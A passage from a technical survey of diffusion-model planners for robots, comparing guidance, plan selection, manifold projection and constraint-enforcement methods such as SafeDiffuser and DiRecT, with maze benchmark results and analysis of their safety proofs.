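A strength above 1 causes a separate problem, even with a sensible label, because it can move samples beyond the labelled examples. Suppose that all plans together follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the plans with the chosen label follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. The classifier-free formula then describes a Gaussian with mean $\omega$, so at $\omega=3$ the samples centre on 3 although the labelled examples centre on 1. The effect is smaller if the label also narrows the distribution. If the labelled plans have a standard deviation of 0.5, the samples at $\omega=3$ centre on only 1.2. π0.7's weights, equivalent to 2.3 to 3.2 on this scale, may therefore not be extreme, since that depends as much on the labels as on the size of the weights.

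### The guidance gap

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, blame infeasible plans mainly on the wrong average. They define the *guidance gap* as the distance between the exact gradient and the one that squared-error training gives, here with $\omega=1$:

$$\Delta(\tau_k) = \Big\| \nabla \log \mathbb E\big[e^{\mathcal J(\tau_0)}\mid\tau_k\big] - \nabla\, \mathbb E\big[\mathcal J(\tau_0)\mid\tau_k\big] \Big\|_2 .$$

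Their proposition is that for any return that isn't constant, some noisy plan $\tau_k$ has

$$\Delta(\tau_k) \ge \frac{c\,\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the plan and $c>0$ doesn't depend on $d$. From this they conclude that the problem worsens with long plans and complicated robots. The error pushes plans off the *data manifold*, the thin region of trajectory space around which the recorded plans lie.

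The bound shows only that some such noisy plan exists, not that the sampler ever comes near one. The proof also assumes that the clean plan behind a noisy one is Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, as if the recordings contained no information about which plans are plausible. Even under that assumption, the result can't hold for every return, because a return that is linear in the entries of the plan gives the same gradient by both routes, which makes the gap zero in any dimension. The $\sqrt d$ rate is better read as a warning about long plans than as an established law. The simpler observation that squared-error training yields the wrong function for exact guidance doesn't depend on this rate.

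### Projecting plans back towards the data

Lee and Choi's remedy, LoMAP, needs no further training, but it does need the recordings at run time. After a guided denoising step has produced $\tau_{k-1}$, it works as follows:

1. Use the noise network to estimate the clean plan behind $\tau_{k-1}$.
2. Find the 5, 10 or 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. Add noise to each of them, up to level $k-1$.
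4. Run a principal component analysis on these noisy neighbours, which finds the directions in which they vary most, and keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. Let the columns of $U$ be those directions.
5. Replace $\tau_{k-1}$ with $UU^\top\tau_{k-1}$, which deletes everything that doesn't lie along them.

The planner then overwrites the first state with the robot's current state, as in Diffuser, and continues. Lee and Choi found that projecting only in the middle and late steps saved time and could improve performance.

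A plan for the largest maze has 1,536 entries (256 steps of six numbers), but the projection in step 5 lets it vary in at most 20 directions. This removes most stray displacements, whatever caused them. But the result is a weighted combination of a few noisy neighbours, so it can still blend a left-hand and a right-hand route into one that goes through the wall.

To count such failures, Lee and Choi drew random start and goal positions in the largest maze, generated several plans for each pair, and marked the pair as failed if any plan crossed a wall. They compared LoMAP with three other steering methods. The first, stochastic sampling from *Inference-Time Policy Steering* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), repeats the sampling several times within each denoising step. The second represents the walls as rows of spheres and follows the gradient of a collision cost. The third fixes intermediate waypoints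 that a separate learned policy proposes.

| Share of start–goal pairs with a wall-crossing plan | 10 plans | 20 plans | 30 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Collision-cost gradient | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Fixed waypoints | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| LoMAP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

LoMAP does best, but more than a third of the pairs still fail. If every plan had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, tripling the number of plans would raise the share of failing pairs from 0.50 to 0.88 for Diffuser and from 0.35 to 0.73 for LoMAP. LoMAP's actual share hardly changes, so the method seems to remove most of the sporadic failures but leave a set of hard pairs on which the planner fails repeatedly.

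This probably does not support the theory of the guidance gap at all, because the maze tests appear to have used no reward guidance. The planner received only a start and a goal, and Lee and Choi list guidance strengths for their other two groups of tasks but none for the mazes. If the maze tests used none, these wall crossings come from the joining and smoothing errors of ordinary sampling, and the table shows that projection repairs those errors. The same applies to the rise in the large-maze score from 123.0 to 151.9.

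In AntMaze, a benchmark run here with guidance, a simulated multi-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The score is the percentage of episodes in which it arrives. LoMAP raised Diffuser's average from 13.3 to 34.2. It raised the average of Hierarchical Diffuser, which first plans a chain of subgoals and then the motion between them, from 55.3 to 86.7. Pictures of the plans show far fewer subgoals on the far side of walls with LoMAP than without it, but there is no count.

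For guided locomotion, Lee and Choi measured feasibility directly, as the squared distance between the next state in a plan and the next state that the simulator produces from the same action. LoMAP reduced this error on all nine datasets, in the best case from 0.829 to 0.506. They did not report the same measurement with guidance switched off, so their results don't show how much of the error guidance caused.

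A smaller demonstration by Lee and Choi gives the clearest sign that guidance itself creates infeasible maze plans, although this evidence also consists of pictures. To find unusual routes, they added a gradient that pushes plans towards rarely visited regions. This produced some unusual routes, but also more plans that ran through walls. LoMAP repaired many of those plans.

### Choosing among unguided plans

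Because strong guidance causes trouble, a planner could instead generate $N$ plans without guidance, score each with a learned critic, and follow the best. Lu and colleagues tested this method in a study that trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models. Starting from their best configuration, they swapped one component at a time and compared total reward. Selecting among unguided plans earned more reward overall than either guidance by a return model or classifier-free guidance. The exception was Franka Kitchen, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, where classifier-free guidance scored slightly higher.

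The comparison may favour selection somewhat, because Lu and colleagues had tuned the rest of the planner with selection in place. They attribute the exception to the mediocre quality of most Kitchen recordings, whereas the maze datasets contain plenty of near-optimal runs. Selection can only choose among plans the model already generates fairly often. If they are right, guidance helps most where it has to move plans furthest from typical data, which is also where the drift is most dangerous.

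Selection is attractive for safety because every candidate comes from the unmodified model. In the two-point example, the best of six samples is $+1$ about 98% of the time, the same as exact reweighting at $\omega=2$, and every sample is one of the two points. Even with the badly fitted Gaussian, the selected sample moves outward slowly as the number of candidates grows. The largest of 50 samples averages about 2.2 and the largest of 500 about 3.0, whereas guidance moves the centre in proportion to $\omega$.

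But selection can make rare failures much more common. Suppose 0.1% of the model's plans cross a wall, and the critic scores these plans highest because they are short. The planner then follows a bad plan whenever at least one candidate is bad. This risk grows with the number of candidates, just as it does with the number of replans. If the candidates are independent, it is 4.9% with 50 candidates and 39% with 500.

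Ki and colleagues found signs of this in their own version of Lu and colleagues' planner. Its average score on AntMaze was 71.0 with a single plan, 79.9 with 50 candidates, and 75.0 with 500. On one of the four AntMaze tasks, the score fell from 86.4 with 5 candidates to 62.2 with 500. In the largest of the simple mazes, with 500 or 5,000 candidates, the critic tends to pick plans that are unlike the data and have inflated value estimates. Yet the score in that maze was higher with 500 candidates (201.8) than with 50 (197.6). A planner can therefore pick plans less like the data without a drop in return, so return is a poor measure of feasibility.

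If a collision check replaces or supplements the critic, extra candidates lower the risk of a collision. If a tenth of all plans cross a wall, the chance that ten independent candidates all do is one in ten billion. Real candidates aren't independent, as the persistently difficult start–goal pairs in the LoMAP test suggest, so the chance would be much higher in hard situations. Selection is also unlikely to find a manoeuvre that the model almost never generates. If only one plan in 10,000 brakes hard enough, 50 candidates will miss it 99.5% of the time. A guided planner might find it. Lu and colleagues measured only total reward and left safety to future work.

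### Steering through the initial noise

Generating 50 plans for each action is expensive. Ki and colleagues propose *Prior Guidance*, which generates one plan but chooses its starting noise with care. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, a noise vector $z$ and the current state $s$ fully determine the plan $g_s(z)$. Ordinarily $z$ comes from a standard Gaussian $p(z)$. Ki and colleagues leave the denoising network untouched and train a small network that outputs a different Gaussian, $p_\psi(z\mid s)$, by maximising

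$$\mathbb E_{z\sim p_\psi}\big[V(g_s(z))\big] - \alpha\, D\big(p_\psi(z\mid s),\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the critic, $D$ is a divergence that grows as the new Gaussian moves away from the standard one, and a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger steering. Conventional offline RL uses the same kind of objective, which rewards high value and penalises leaving the recorded behaviour. For diffusion models the penalty is normally hard to compute, because the probability of a finished plan is hard to evaluate. Ki and colleagues prove that if $g_s$ is one-to-one, the divergence between the two distributions of plans equals the divergence between the two distributions of noise, since the change-of-variables factors cancel. The noise distributions are Gaussian, so their divergence has a simple formula. A second critic scores the noise directly, which avoids the need to compute gradients through the whole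 denoising process.

On AntMaze, Prior Guidance averaged 83.4 and selection among 50 candidates averaged 79.9. On Franka Kitchen, the averages were 81.3 and 74.8. Ki and colleagues, who used 20 sampling steps, acknowledge that the one-to-one property holds only approximately when the sampler takes few steps.

The method avoids one source of drift because no gradient changes the plan during denoising, but its plans can still be infeasible. Soh and Lim showed that samplers like DDIM turn some region of the noise into plans that fall between two valid routes. The learned Gaussian can move towards that region if the critic overrates those plans. The distance it moves limits how much the failure probability can rise. Suppose failures occupy 0.1% of the standard Gaussian and training shifts its mean by a distance $m$ without changing its spread. The failure probability can then rise to at most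 $\Phi(m-3.09)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 1.8% for $m=1$ and 46% for $m=3$. The divergence penalty discourages large shifts, so it also helps limit failures, but calculating the bound requires knowing the failure rate of the unsteered model.

### Return at different strengths

Existing sweeps of guidance strength record only the return at each setting. An experiment that also recorded the share of infeasible plans would settle how dangerous strong guidance is.

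Ki and colleagues varied $\alpha$ over several orders of magnitude, with smaller values giving stronger guidance. On a hopping task, the score rose from 51.4 at $\alpha=10$ to 97.5 at $\alpha=0.01$, then slipped to 93.5 at 0.001. On a running task, it stayed between 92.8 and 95.2 until $\alpha$ fell from 0.01 to 0.001, when it collapsed to 8.2. An engineer would have had no warning from the earlier scores. On one AntMaze task, the score was 76.0 at $\alpha=10$ and 21.8 at $\alpha=0.1$. Stronger guidance can therefore help a great deal, make little difference, or ruin the controller, and the best setting for one task would be disastrous for another.

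Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, varied the strength of ordinary gradient guidance inside a larger method for robot-arm tasks. At strengths of 25, 50, 100 and 200, the scores were 38.1, 38.6, 37.8 and 36.0 for placing blocks on assigned targets, and 67.8, 68.2, 67.1 and 64.0 for a harder task in which the arm has to find the better of two areas for the blocks. Scores fell only slightly over this eightfold range, but the planner generates many varied plans, refines them and picks the best, so it discards most bad samples before they can affect the score.

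Their theory explains why the starting point matters. They consider a reward with two peaks, a narrow one among the data and a broader one away from the data. If guidance begins from pure noise, the broad peak dominates and the sample can settle there. If it begins from an unguided plan with a little noise added, the sample stays among the data and climbs the narrow peak. Their planner therefore generates whole plans first, then applies guidance to partly re-noised copies. The proof covers only one arrangement of peaks, and a real reward may not have its highest value among the data.

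Conventional RL policies have a comparable setting, the weight that training puts on staying close to recorded behaviour. Training fixes that weight, so testers examine the same policy that the robot later runs. But one line of configuration can change a diffusion planner's guidance strength after testing, and tests at $\omega=1$ are weak evidence about the planner's behaviour at $\omega=5$.

### When the push is for safety

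Everything so far concerned pushes towards reward, but the sampler treats a push away from an obstacle in the same way. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, use the term *manifold rupture* for what happens when a safety correction drives a plan off the data manifold. Let $D$ be the plan's distance from the manifold, $f_\perp$ the part of the safety push that points away from it, $C$ the greatest length of the learned score, and $R$ an allowance for noise and for the curvature of the manifold. Yang and colleagues prove that if

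$$D\,\big(\|f_\perp\| - C\big) > \tfrac12 R,$$

then a sufficiently small denoising step increases the plan's expected squared distance from the data. In other words, the outward push beats the strongest pull that the network can exert. The theorem covers one step, and later steps may bring the plan back.

To see whether such strong pushes occur, Yang and colleagues compared the sizes of the safety correction and the learned score over 100 episodes in the largest maze, counting only the moments when the correction was active. The correction exceeded the score at least once in every episode. The median ratio of correction to score was 78.7, and the maximum was over 4,000. These figures use the whole correction rather than only its outward part, so they show that rupture is possible but not that the theorem's condition held.

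Success rates in the same maze are more practical evidence. Yang and colleagues placed a circular forbidden region near a narrow corner and ran each method on 100 random start-goal pairs. SafeDiffuser, which they reproduced for this test, keeps the plan out of forbidden regions by correcting each denoising step, as described in the next section.

| Method | Reached goal safely | Hit a wall | Entered forbidden region | Smallest planned margin |
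|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.92 |
| Safety gradient | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.92 |
| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | 0.01 |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.77 |

The plain safety gradient changed almost nothing, presumably because it was too weak. SafeDiffuser's correction was strong enough to give the plans a positive margin from the forbidden circle, but the robot hit walls in 40 of 100 episodes instead of 26. The difference is about two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. It is what one would expect if the correction, which doesn't account for walls, pushes plans out of the circle and into the nearest wall. Lee and Choi's collision-cost gradient did account for walls, but it still barely improved on plain Diffuser. They suspect that gradients work poorly when the free space has an irregular shape.

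Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser finds a safe route through a graph instead of using guidance to push the plan. Before deployment, Yang and colleagues train a network that sorts recorded states into a limited number of clusters, about 60 in the maze. Each cluster becomes a node in the graph, and an arrow joins two nodes if a recording contains a move from the first to the second within a fixed number of steps. At run time, the planner deletes every node whose representative state lies in a forbidden region. It then searches for the remaining path to the goal with the lowest total weight, where each arrow's weight combines distance with how rarely the transition appears in the recordings. A diffusion model then fills in the motion between successive nodes, with both ends of each segment fixed.

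The comparison with Diffuser doesn't isolate the effect of removing safety gradients, because the graph also helps with ordinary walls and gives the diffusion model much shorter segments to fill. One variation shows that staying near the data helps, since success fell from 98% to 80% when the search considered only distance and ignored how well the recordings supported each transition.

Yang and colleagues also bound the probability that the motion strays further from its expected course than a safety margin $\delta$. For a plan of length $H$ in $M$ equal segments,

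$$P(\text{violation}) \le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\sigma^2H}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the generated motion varies. If $\delta^2/(\sigma^2H)=0.5$, the bound is 0.74 for one segment, 0.07 for five and 0.0009 for ten. It assumes that the segments err independently and that each error behaves like a random walk pinned at both ends. Measurements in the maze roughly fit both assumptions, but neither allows for a network that makes the same mistake every time it crosses a particular corner.

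Deleting nodes works only for hazards that someone can mark on the graph before the search begins. It has an advantage over gradient guidance when the forbidden region blocks every recorded path to the goal. The search then finds no path and the robot can stop, whereas a guided sampler will still output a plan.

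## Can hard constraints be enforced while a plan is being generated?

Guidance can only weigh collisions against reward, so several research groups have tried to impose constraints during denoising. At each step, the network produces its usual output, and a separate calculation changes that output until it satisfies a stated condition. Some of these methods have proofs that the finished plan avoids a specified obstacle. The proofs depend on conditions that are easy to miss, and a plan that satisfies every constraint may still be impossible for any machine to follow.

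### Control barrier functions

SafeDiffuser, which later papers in this area usually take as a baseline, gets its guarantee from control theory. Let a robot's state $x$ change according to

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the control input and $f$ and $g$ describe the robot's dynamics. An engineer writes a function $b(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot that has to stay outside a disc of radius 1 around the origin, $b(x)=|x|^2-1$ works. The safe set is *forward invariant* if a robot that starts inside it never leaves.

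The function $b$ is a *control barrier function* if in every safe state the robot has some input available that satisfies

$$\nabla b(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \alpha\big(b(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes, so the condition lets $b$ fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary but only slowly when it is near. On the boundary, $b$ cannot fall at all. By a standard theorem, a Lipschitz continuous controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the safe set forward invariant. For example, with $\alpha(b)=b$, a robot that starts at distance 2 from the centre has $b=3$, and $b$ then never falls below $3e^{-t}$, which is always positive.

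Engineers can enforce this condition on a conventional RL policy. Each time the policy outputs an action, a small optimisation finds the nearest action that meets the condition. The optimisation has only a handful of variables, but it requires knowing $f$ and $g$.

### One denoising step in SafeDiffuser

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply the condition to diffusion time instead of execution time. A denoising step moves every waypoint of the plan a little, and they treat that displacement, divided by the step length $\Delta$, as a velocity. The software can give the waypoints any velocity it likes, so the method doesn't need the robot's dynamics. Each step goes as follows:

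1. Let the network perform its ordinary denoising step, and compute the velocity $\hat v_t$ that this step gives to each waypoint $x_t$.
2. Find the velocities $\nu_t$ that minimise $\sum_t|\nu_t-\hat v_t|^2$ subject to $\nabla b(x_t)\cdot\nu_t+\alpha(b(x_t))\ge 0$ for every $t$.
3. Move the waypoints with $\nu_t$ instead of $\hat v_t$, and pass the result to the next denoising step.

Step 2 is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, for which reliable solvers exist. With a single obstacle the answer is a formula:

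$$\nu = \hat v + \frac{\max\big(0,\,-\nabla b\cdot\hat v-\alpha(b)\big)}{|\nabla b|^2}\,\nabla b .$$

For example, a waypoint at $(0.5, 0)$ is inside the forbidden disc. There $b=0.25-1=-0.75$ and $\nabla b=(1,0)$, so with $\alpha(b)=b$ the condition is $\nu_x-0.75\ge 0$, which means the waypoint must move outwards at a speed of at least 0.75. If the network outputs $(-0.2, 0.3)$, the program changes only the outward component, giving $(0.75, 0.3)$. It doesn't change an output of $(1, 0.3)$, which already satisfies the condition.

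The required speed grows towards the middle of the disc. At distance $r$ from the centre it is $(1-r^2)/(2r)$, which is 0.75 at $r=0.5$ and about 50 at $r=0.01$. At the exact centre $\nabla b$ is zero and no velocity satisfies the condition. Random noise will almost never put a waypoint exactly there, but it can put one so close that the correction is far larger than anything the network proposes. This may be one source of the very large safety corrections that Yang and colleagues measured.

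### Local traps and three versions

The barrier condition pushes each waypoint straight away from the centre of the obstacle, regardless of where the neighbouring waypoints are moving. Suppose the network is denoising towards a straight path from left to right through the centre of the disc. Waypoints left of the centre move left and those right of it move right, so they form two clusters on opposite edges with a jump of length 2 between them. Every waypoint is safe, but the path between the clusters crosses the whole disc. Xiao and colleagues use the term *local trap* for a waypoint stuck on an obstacle's boundary with a long jump to the waypoint before it. Later denoising steps could repair the path by moving some waypoints back through the disc and round one side, but the barrier condition forbids re-entry.

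They offer three versions of the method, which differ in how early the constraint takes hold.

The *robust* version enforces the condition at every denoising step, with $b-\gamma$ in place of $b$, where $\gamma$ is a small safety margin. It is the most prone to traps. Xiao and colleagues recommend it when the forbidden regions are convex, arguing that traps don't occur in that case. However, the disc above is convex and still produces a trap.

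The *relaxed* version adds a slack variable $r_t$ for each waypoint and penalises its square:

$$\nabla b\cdot\nu_t+\varepsilon(b-\gamma)+w_k r_t\ge 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the slope of a linear $\alpha$. In the maze tests the weight $w_k$ is 100 until the last ten denoising steps and zero after that. A weight of 100 makes slack almost free. If the network proposes no movement in the worked example, and the margin is ignored, the cheapest solution is an outward speed of 0.000075 instead of 0.75. So this version is close to ordinary sampling until the last ten steps, when the constraint becomes hard.

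The *time-varying* version starts with a smaller obstacle and grows it as the plan is generated. It replaces $b\ge 0$ with $b\ge\sigma(k)$, where $\sigma$ starts low enough that every waypoint is outside the smaller obstacle and rises to zero by the end. The condition becomes $\nabla b\cdot\nu_t-\dot\sigma+\alpha(b-\sigma)\ge 0$, so the waypoints must move away as fast as the boundary advances. In the maze tests, the growth follows a sigmoid curve that stops at about 99.7% of the ellipse's full width. The theorem requires 100%, but the measured plans still cleared the full obstacle.

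### Results in the maze

Xiao and colleagues added two forbidden regions to the largest maze, an ellipse and a squarer shape called a superellipse. The recordings were made without regard to either region, so the model had never learned to avoid them. Each plan had 384 waypoints and took 256 denoising steps. The table gives the smallest value of $b$ over 100 runs, where $b$ is $-1$ at the centre of a region and zero on its edge. The trap rate is the share of plans with at least one trapped waypoint.

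| Method | Smallest $b$, ellipse | Smallest $b$, superellipse | Task score | Seconds per denoising step | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | 0.006 | – |
| Safety guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.384 | 0.053 | – |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.519 | 0.106 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.557 | 0.107 | 46% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.543 | 0.107 | 47% |

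All three versions satisfied both constraints in every run, and the score fell by 5% at most. Safety guidance, which uses a gradient to push waypoints outwards whenever they violate a constraint, did much worse on both constraint satisfaction and score. The smallest value for two of the versions equals the margin $\gamma=0.01$, which suggests that these figures describe the generated plans rather than the motion that followed.

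The trap rates seriously qualify these results. Every plan from the robust version contained at least two trapped waypoints, and so did about a fifth of the plans from the other two versions. The task score barely reflects this because the maze task rewards only being near the goal. Xiao and colleagues also report the negative log-likelihood, which measures how far the output departs from the learned distribution. It rose only from 4.50 for Diffuser to 4.58 for the robust version, well within the spread between runs. This measure averages over 384 waypoints, so it seems poorly suited to detecting one or two impossible jumps.

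Enforcing the constraints can take much less time than the table shows. At 0.106 seconds a step, a full plan takes 27 seconds. A closed-form solution that considers only the two constraints closest to being violated takes 0.007 seconds a step, or about 1.8 seconds a plan, with similar safety and scores. Running the relaxed version only in the last ten steps also kept every plan safe, at an average of 0.011 seconds a step. Enforcing the condition in the last step alone left violations, and at least three steps were needed.

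On two simulated walking robots under a low roof, the robust version removed all collisions from the plans, but the score fell by 10% on one robot and 5% on the other. On a robot arm with joint limits, the reward rose from 0.650 to 0.925, perhaps because the limits also kept the arm from colliding with itself.

The 2023 preprint reports quite different scores, with Diffuser at 1.016 in the maze and the three versions between 0.762 and 0.806, so safety appeared to reduce performance by a fifth to a quarter. The preprint's method also ran 50 extra denoising steps, and its smallest constraint values were a few ten-millionths below zero.

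### Does the guarantee hold in finite time?

Those tiny negative values have a mathematical explanation. A barrier function ordinarily protects a system that starts out safe, but a plan starts as noise, so some waypoints will probably begin inside the obstacle and must leave it before the last denoising step. Xiao and colleagues therefore define *finite-time diffusion invariance* to mean that every waypoint is safe from some denoising step onwards.

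Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *SafeDiffuser*, used the plain condition with $\alpha(b)=\varepsilon b$. For a waypoint that starts at $b_0<0$, it guarantees only

$$b \ge b_0\,e^{-\varepsilon s}$$

after $s$ units of diffusion time. In the worked example the bound is $-0.75e^{-s}$, which is about $-0.005$ after five units and still negative after fifty. The waypoint approaches the boundary for ever and need not cross it.

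The preprint tries to close the gap with a probabilistic argument. Each denoising step adds random noise, so a waypoint near the boundary has some probability $p$ of jumping across, after which the condition keeps it there. Over $j$ remaining steps, the probability of crossing is $1-(1-p)^j$, which the preprint calls "almost" 1 for large $j$. But the proof doesn't calculate $p$, and it considers only one waypoint at a time. If $p$ were 0.1 with 50 steps left, one waypoint would cross with probability 99.5%, but 40 independent waypoints would all cross with probability only 81%. Denoising noise also usually shrinks towards the end, which makes waypoints that haven't yet crossed less likely to do so.

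The 2025 version repairs this with the margin. Because the condition now uses $b-\gamma$, the waypoint approaches $b=\gamma$ exponentially, and it passes $b=0$ on the way. In the example with $\gamma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is $b\ge 0.01-0.76e^{-s}$, which turns positive after $\ln 76\approx 4.3$ units. The theorem requires

$$\gamma \ge |\gamma-b_0|\,e^{-\varepsilon N},$$

where $N$ is the number of denoising steps, each counted as one unit of time. With 256 steps this holds with an enormous amount to spare, and the appeal to chance is gone.

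*MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), which extends the method to several robots, instead changes $\alpha$ so that the push doesn't fade too fast near the boundary. The integral of $1/\alpha$ up to zero must be finite, which is true for a square root but not for the linear choice. In the example, a push of $\sqrt{|b|}$ brings the waypoint to the boundary after $2\sqrt{0.75}\approx 1.7$ units.

Both repairs assume continuous motion, but a computer moves the waypoints in discrete steps. Suppose a plan has to stay inside a disc of radius 1, so that $b=1-|x|^2$, and a waypoint is on the edge at $(1,0)$. The unshifted condition allows the velocity $(0,0.5)$, because it is tangent to the edge. After a step of length 1, the waypoint is at $(1,0.5)$, where $b=-0.25$. If the plan must instead stay outside a round obstacle, the curvature helps, because a step along the edge ends outside the obstacle. *MA-SafeDiffuser*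 states that the steps must be small enough for the push to outweigh the discretization error. No fixed step size achieves this all the way to the boundary, because the push shrinks to zero there, so a margin still seems prudent.

The theorem also assumes that the solver finds velocities that meet the condition at every step. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) tested SafeDiffuser in a maze with a narrow passage, adding constraints that required successive waypoints to follow a model of the motion. None of the 100 plans produced by either the robust or the time-varying version avoided the obstacles. The solver's assumption failed in this test, so the result doesn't refute the theorem, but an engineer who adds realistic constraints can't count on that assumption.

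### Projection at every step

A more direct correction moves the noisy plan to the nearest point of the safe set $S$ after every denoising step:

$$x_{k-1} = \Pi_S(\text{ordinary step}), \qquad \Pi_S(z)=\arg\min_{x\in S}\|x-z\|^2 .$$

In the disc example, projection immediately moves the waypoint at $(0.5,0)$ to $(1,0)$. If the projection succeeds in the last step, the plan satisfies the constraint exactly, without the need for a convergence argument. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto introduced this approach for diffusion models in 2024.

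An ideal method would remove the unsafe plans from the learned distribution and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Generating plans until one passes a safety check does exactly this, but it is impractical when safe plans are rare. In Giaretta and colleagues' mazes, none of Diffuser's 100 plans passed.

Projection concentrates samples on the boundary of the forbidden region. For example, if a two-dimensional Gaussian has variance 1 in each direction and the disc of radius 1 at its centre is forbidden, about 39% of samples fall inside the disc. Projecting the finished samples would move all of these exactly onto the circle, where the ideal method would put none. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with projection at every step, in which the samples also concentrated on the boundary. For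 a planner, this means many paths that graze the obstacle.

In theory, repeated projection with small steps samples approximately from the ideal distribution if the safe set is convex and the learned distribution has a single smooth peak of the right kind. A speed limit defines a convex set, but the space around an obstacle is not convex. For non-convex sets, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the iterations approach a stationary point, where the method's updates no longer change the plan.

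### Constrained Diffusers: putting a price on violations

Zhang and colleagues propose two cheaper methods that avoid solving an optimisation problem at each step. Write the constraint as $c(x)\le 0$, for instance with $c=-b$. The *primal-dual* method attaches a price $\lambda\ge 0$ to violations and updates plan and price together:

$$x_{k-1}=x_k+\tfrac{\beta_k}{2}\big(\nabla\log p(x_k)-\lambda\nabla c(x_k)\big)+\sqrt{\beta_k}\,z, \qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda+\eta\,c(x_k)\big).$$

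The Lagrange multiplier grows while the plan violates the constraint, pushing the plan more strongly toward safety, and shrinks once the plan is safe. The *augmented Lagrangian* method adds a quadratic penalty whose weight increases at every step, so violations that persist are penalized more heavily.

When the multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed, the first update samples from $p(x)\,e^{-\lambda c(x)}$, which has the same form as guidance by a return model. The primal-dual method is in effect guidance that adjusts its strength $\lambda$ automatically, so it also makes violations less frequent but doesn't rule them out.

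In their theory, Zhang and colleagues require $c\le 0$ only on average over plans, which is weaker than requiring it for every plan. If half of all plans clear an obstacle by ten centimetres and half overlap it by ten, the average constraint holds. They suggest replacing $c$ with its positive part, so that safe plans can't compensate for unsafe ones. But the smooth version they offer for computation, $c/(1+e^{-c})$, is negative for safe plans and so still allows some compensation. In practice, the algorithm uses the current plan's violation instead of the average, which brings it closer to correcting each plan separately. The proof shows convergence only to a local optimum, and only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee for every sample.

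Their tests show what the trade buys. In the large maze with one added obstacle, they summed the violations along each plan:

| Method | Total violation | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 12.400 | 0.0022 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.000 | 0.2219 |
| Projection | 0.000 | 0.0083 |
| Primal-dual | 0.069 | 0.0028 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.033 | 0.0029 |

The less computationally demanding methods removed over 99% of the violation with about 30% more computation per step, though they also ran 200 extra steps. SafeDiffuser's hundredfold increase in computation comes from using a general-purpose solver, and Xiao and colleagues' closed-form solution would narrow that gap considerably. All four constrained methods moved the plans by similar distances from Diffuser's originals, so this test provides no evidence that any of them preserves the learned behaviour better than the others.

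Computation time matters more when the robot replans after every action. On a hopping task, projection took 0.93 seconds per denoising step and a plan took 300 steps, or more than four and a half minutes per action. The primal-dual method needed less than a second. On a simulated robot hand with 30 action dimensions, it cut the rate of violations from 74% to 2.9%, but it would still break a hard limit regularly.

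Zhang and colleagues add a barrier condition of their own, and theirs runs along the planned execution time. For successive states in the plan, they require

$$b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(x_t), \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

With $\alpha=0.85$, a plan may use up at most 85% of its remaining margin in one step. With $\alpha=1$, the condition reduces to $b\ge 0$. The condition limits how fast a plan may approach danger. SafeDiffuser's condition does not, because it applies to denoising steps. In a swimming task, the limit lowered planned violations from 1.80 to 0.08 for the augmented Lagrangian method but made no difference for the primal-dual method.

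### DiRecT: constraining only the clean plan

Giaretta and colleagues object to all methods that force noisy plans to be safe, because a constraint applies to the finished plan and a noisy version of a safe plan may well violate it. Suppose a clean waypoint lies at distance 2 from the centre of the disc. Diffusion shrinks the clean signal as it adds noise, so at a level where $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}=0.3$ the waypoint's average position is at distance 0.6, inside the disc. Pushing it out to the disc's edge at 1 makes it look like the noisy version of a waypoint at 3.3, which distorts a plan that was already safe.

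Their method, DiRecT, corrects an estimate of the finished plan instead. Each step works as follows:

1. Perform the ordinary denoising step to get $\bar x_{k-1}$.
2. Use the network to estimate the clean plan $\tilde x_0$ behind it.
3. Find the plan $\hat x_0$ in the safe set that is closest to $\tilde x_0$, optionally trading closeness against a cost such as path length.
4. Shift the noisy plan by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k-1}}\,(\hat x_0-\tilde x_0)$ and continue.
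5. After the last step, return $\hat x_0$ itself.

The factor in step 4 keeps corrections small early on, while the plan is mostly noise. Giaretta and colleagues derive the procedure from an optimal control problem in which the sampler must reach the safe set with as little interference as possible. Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so they approximate it by looking one step ahead.

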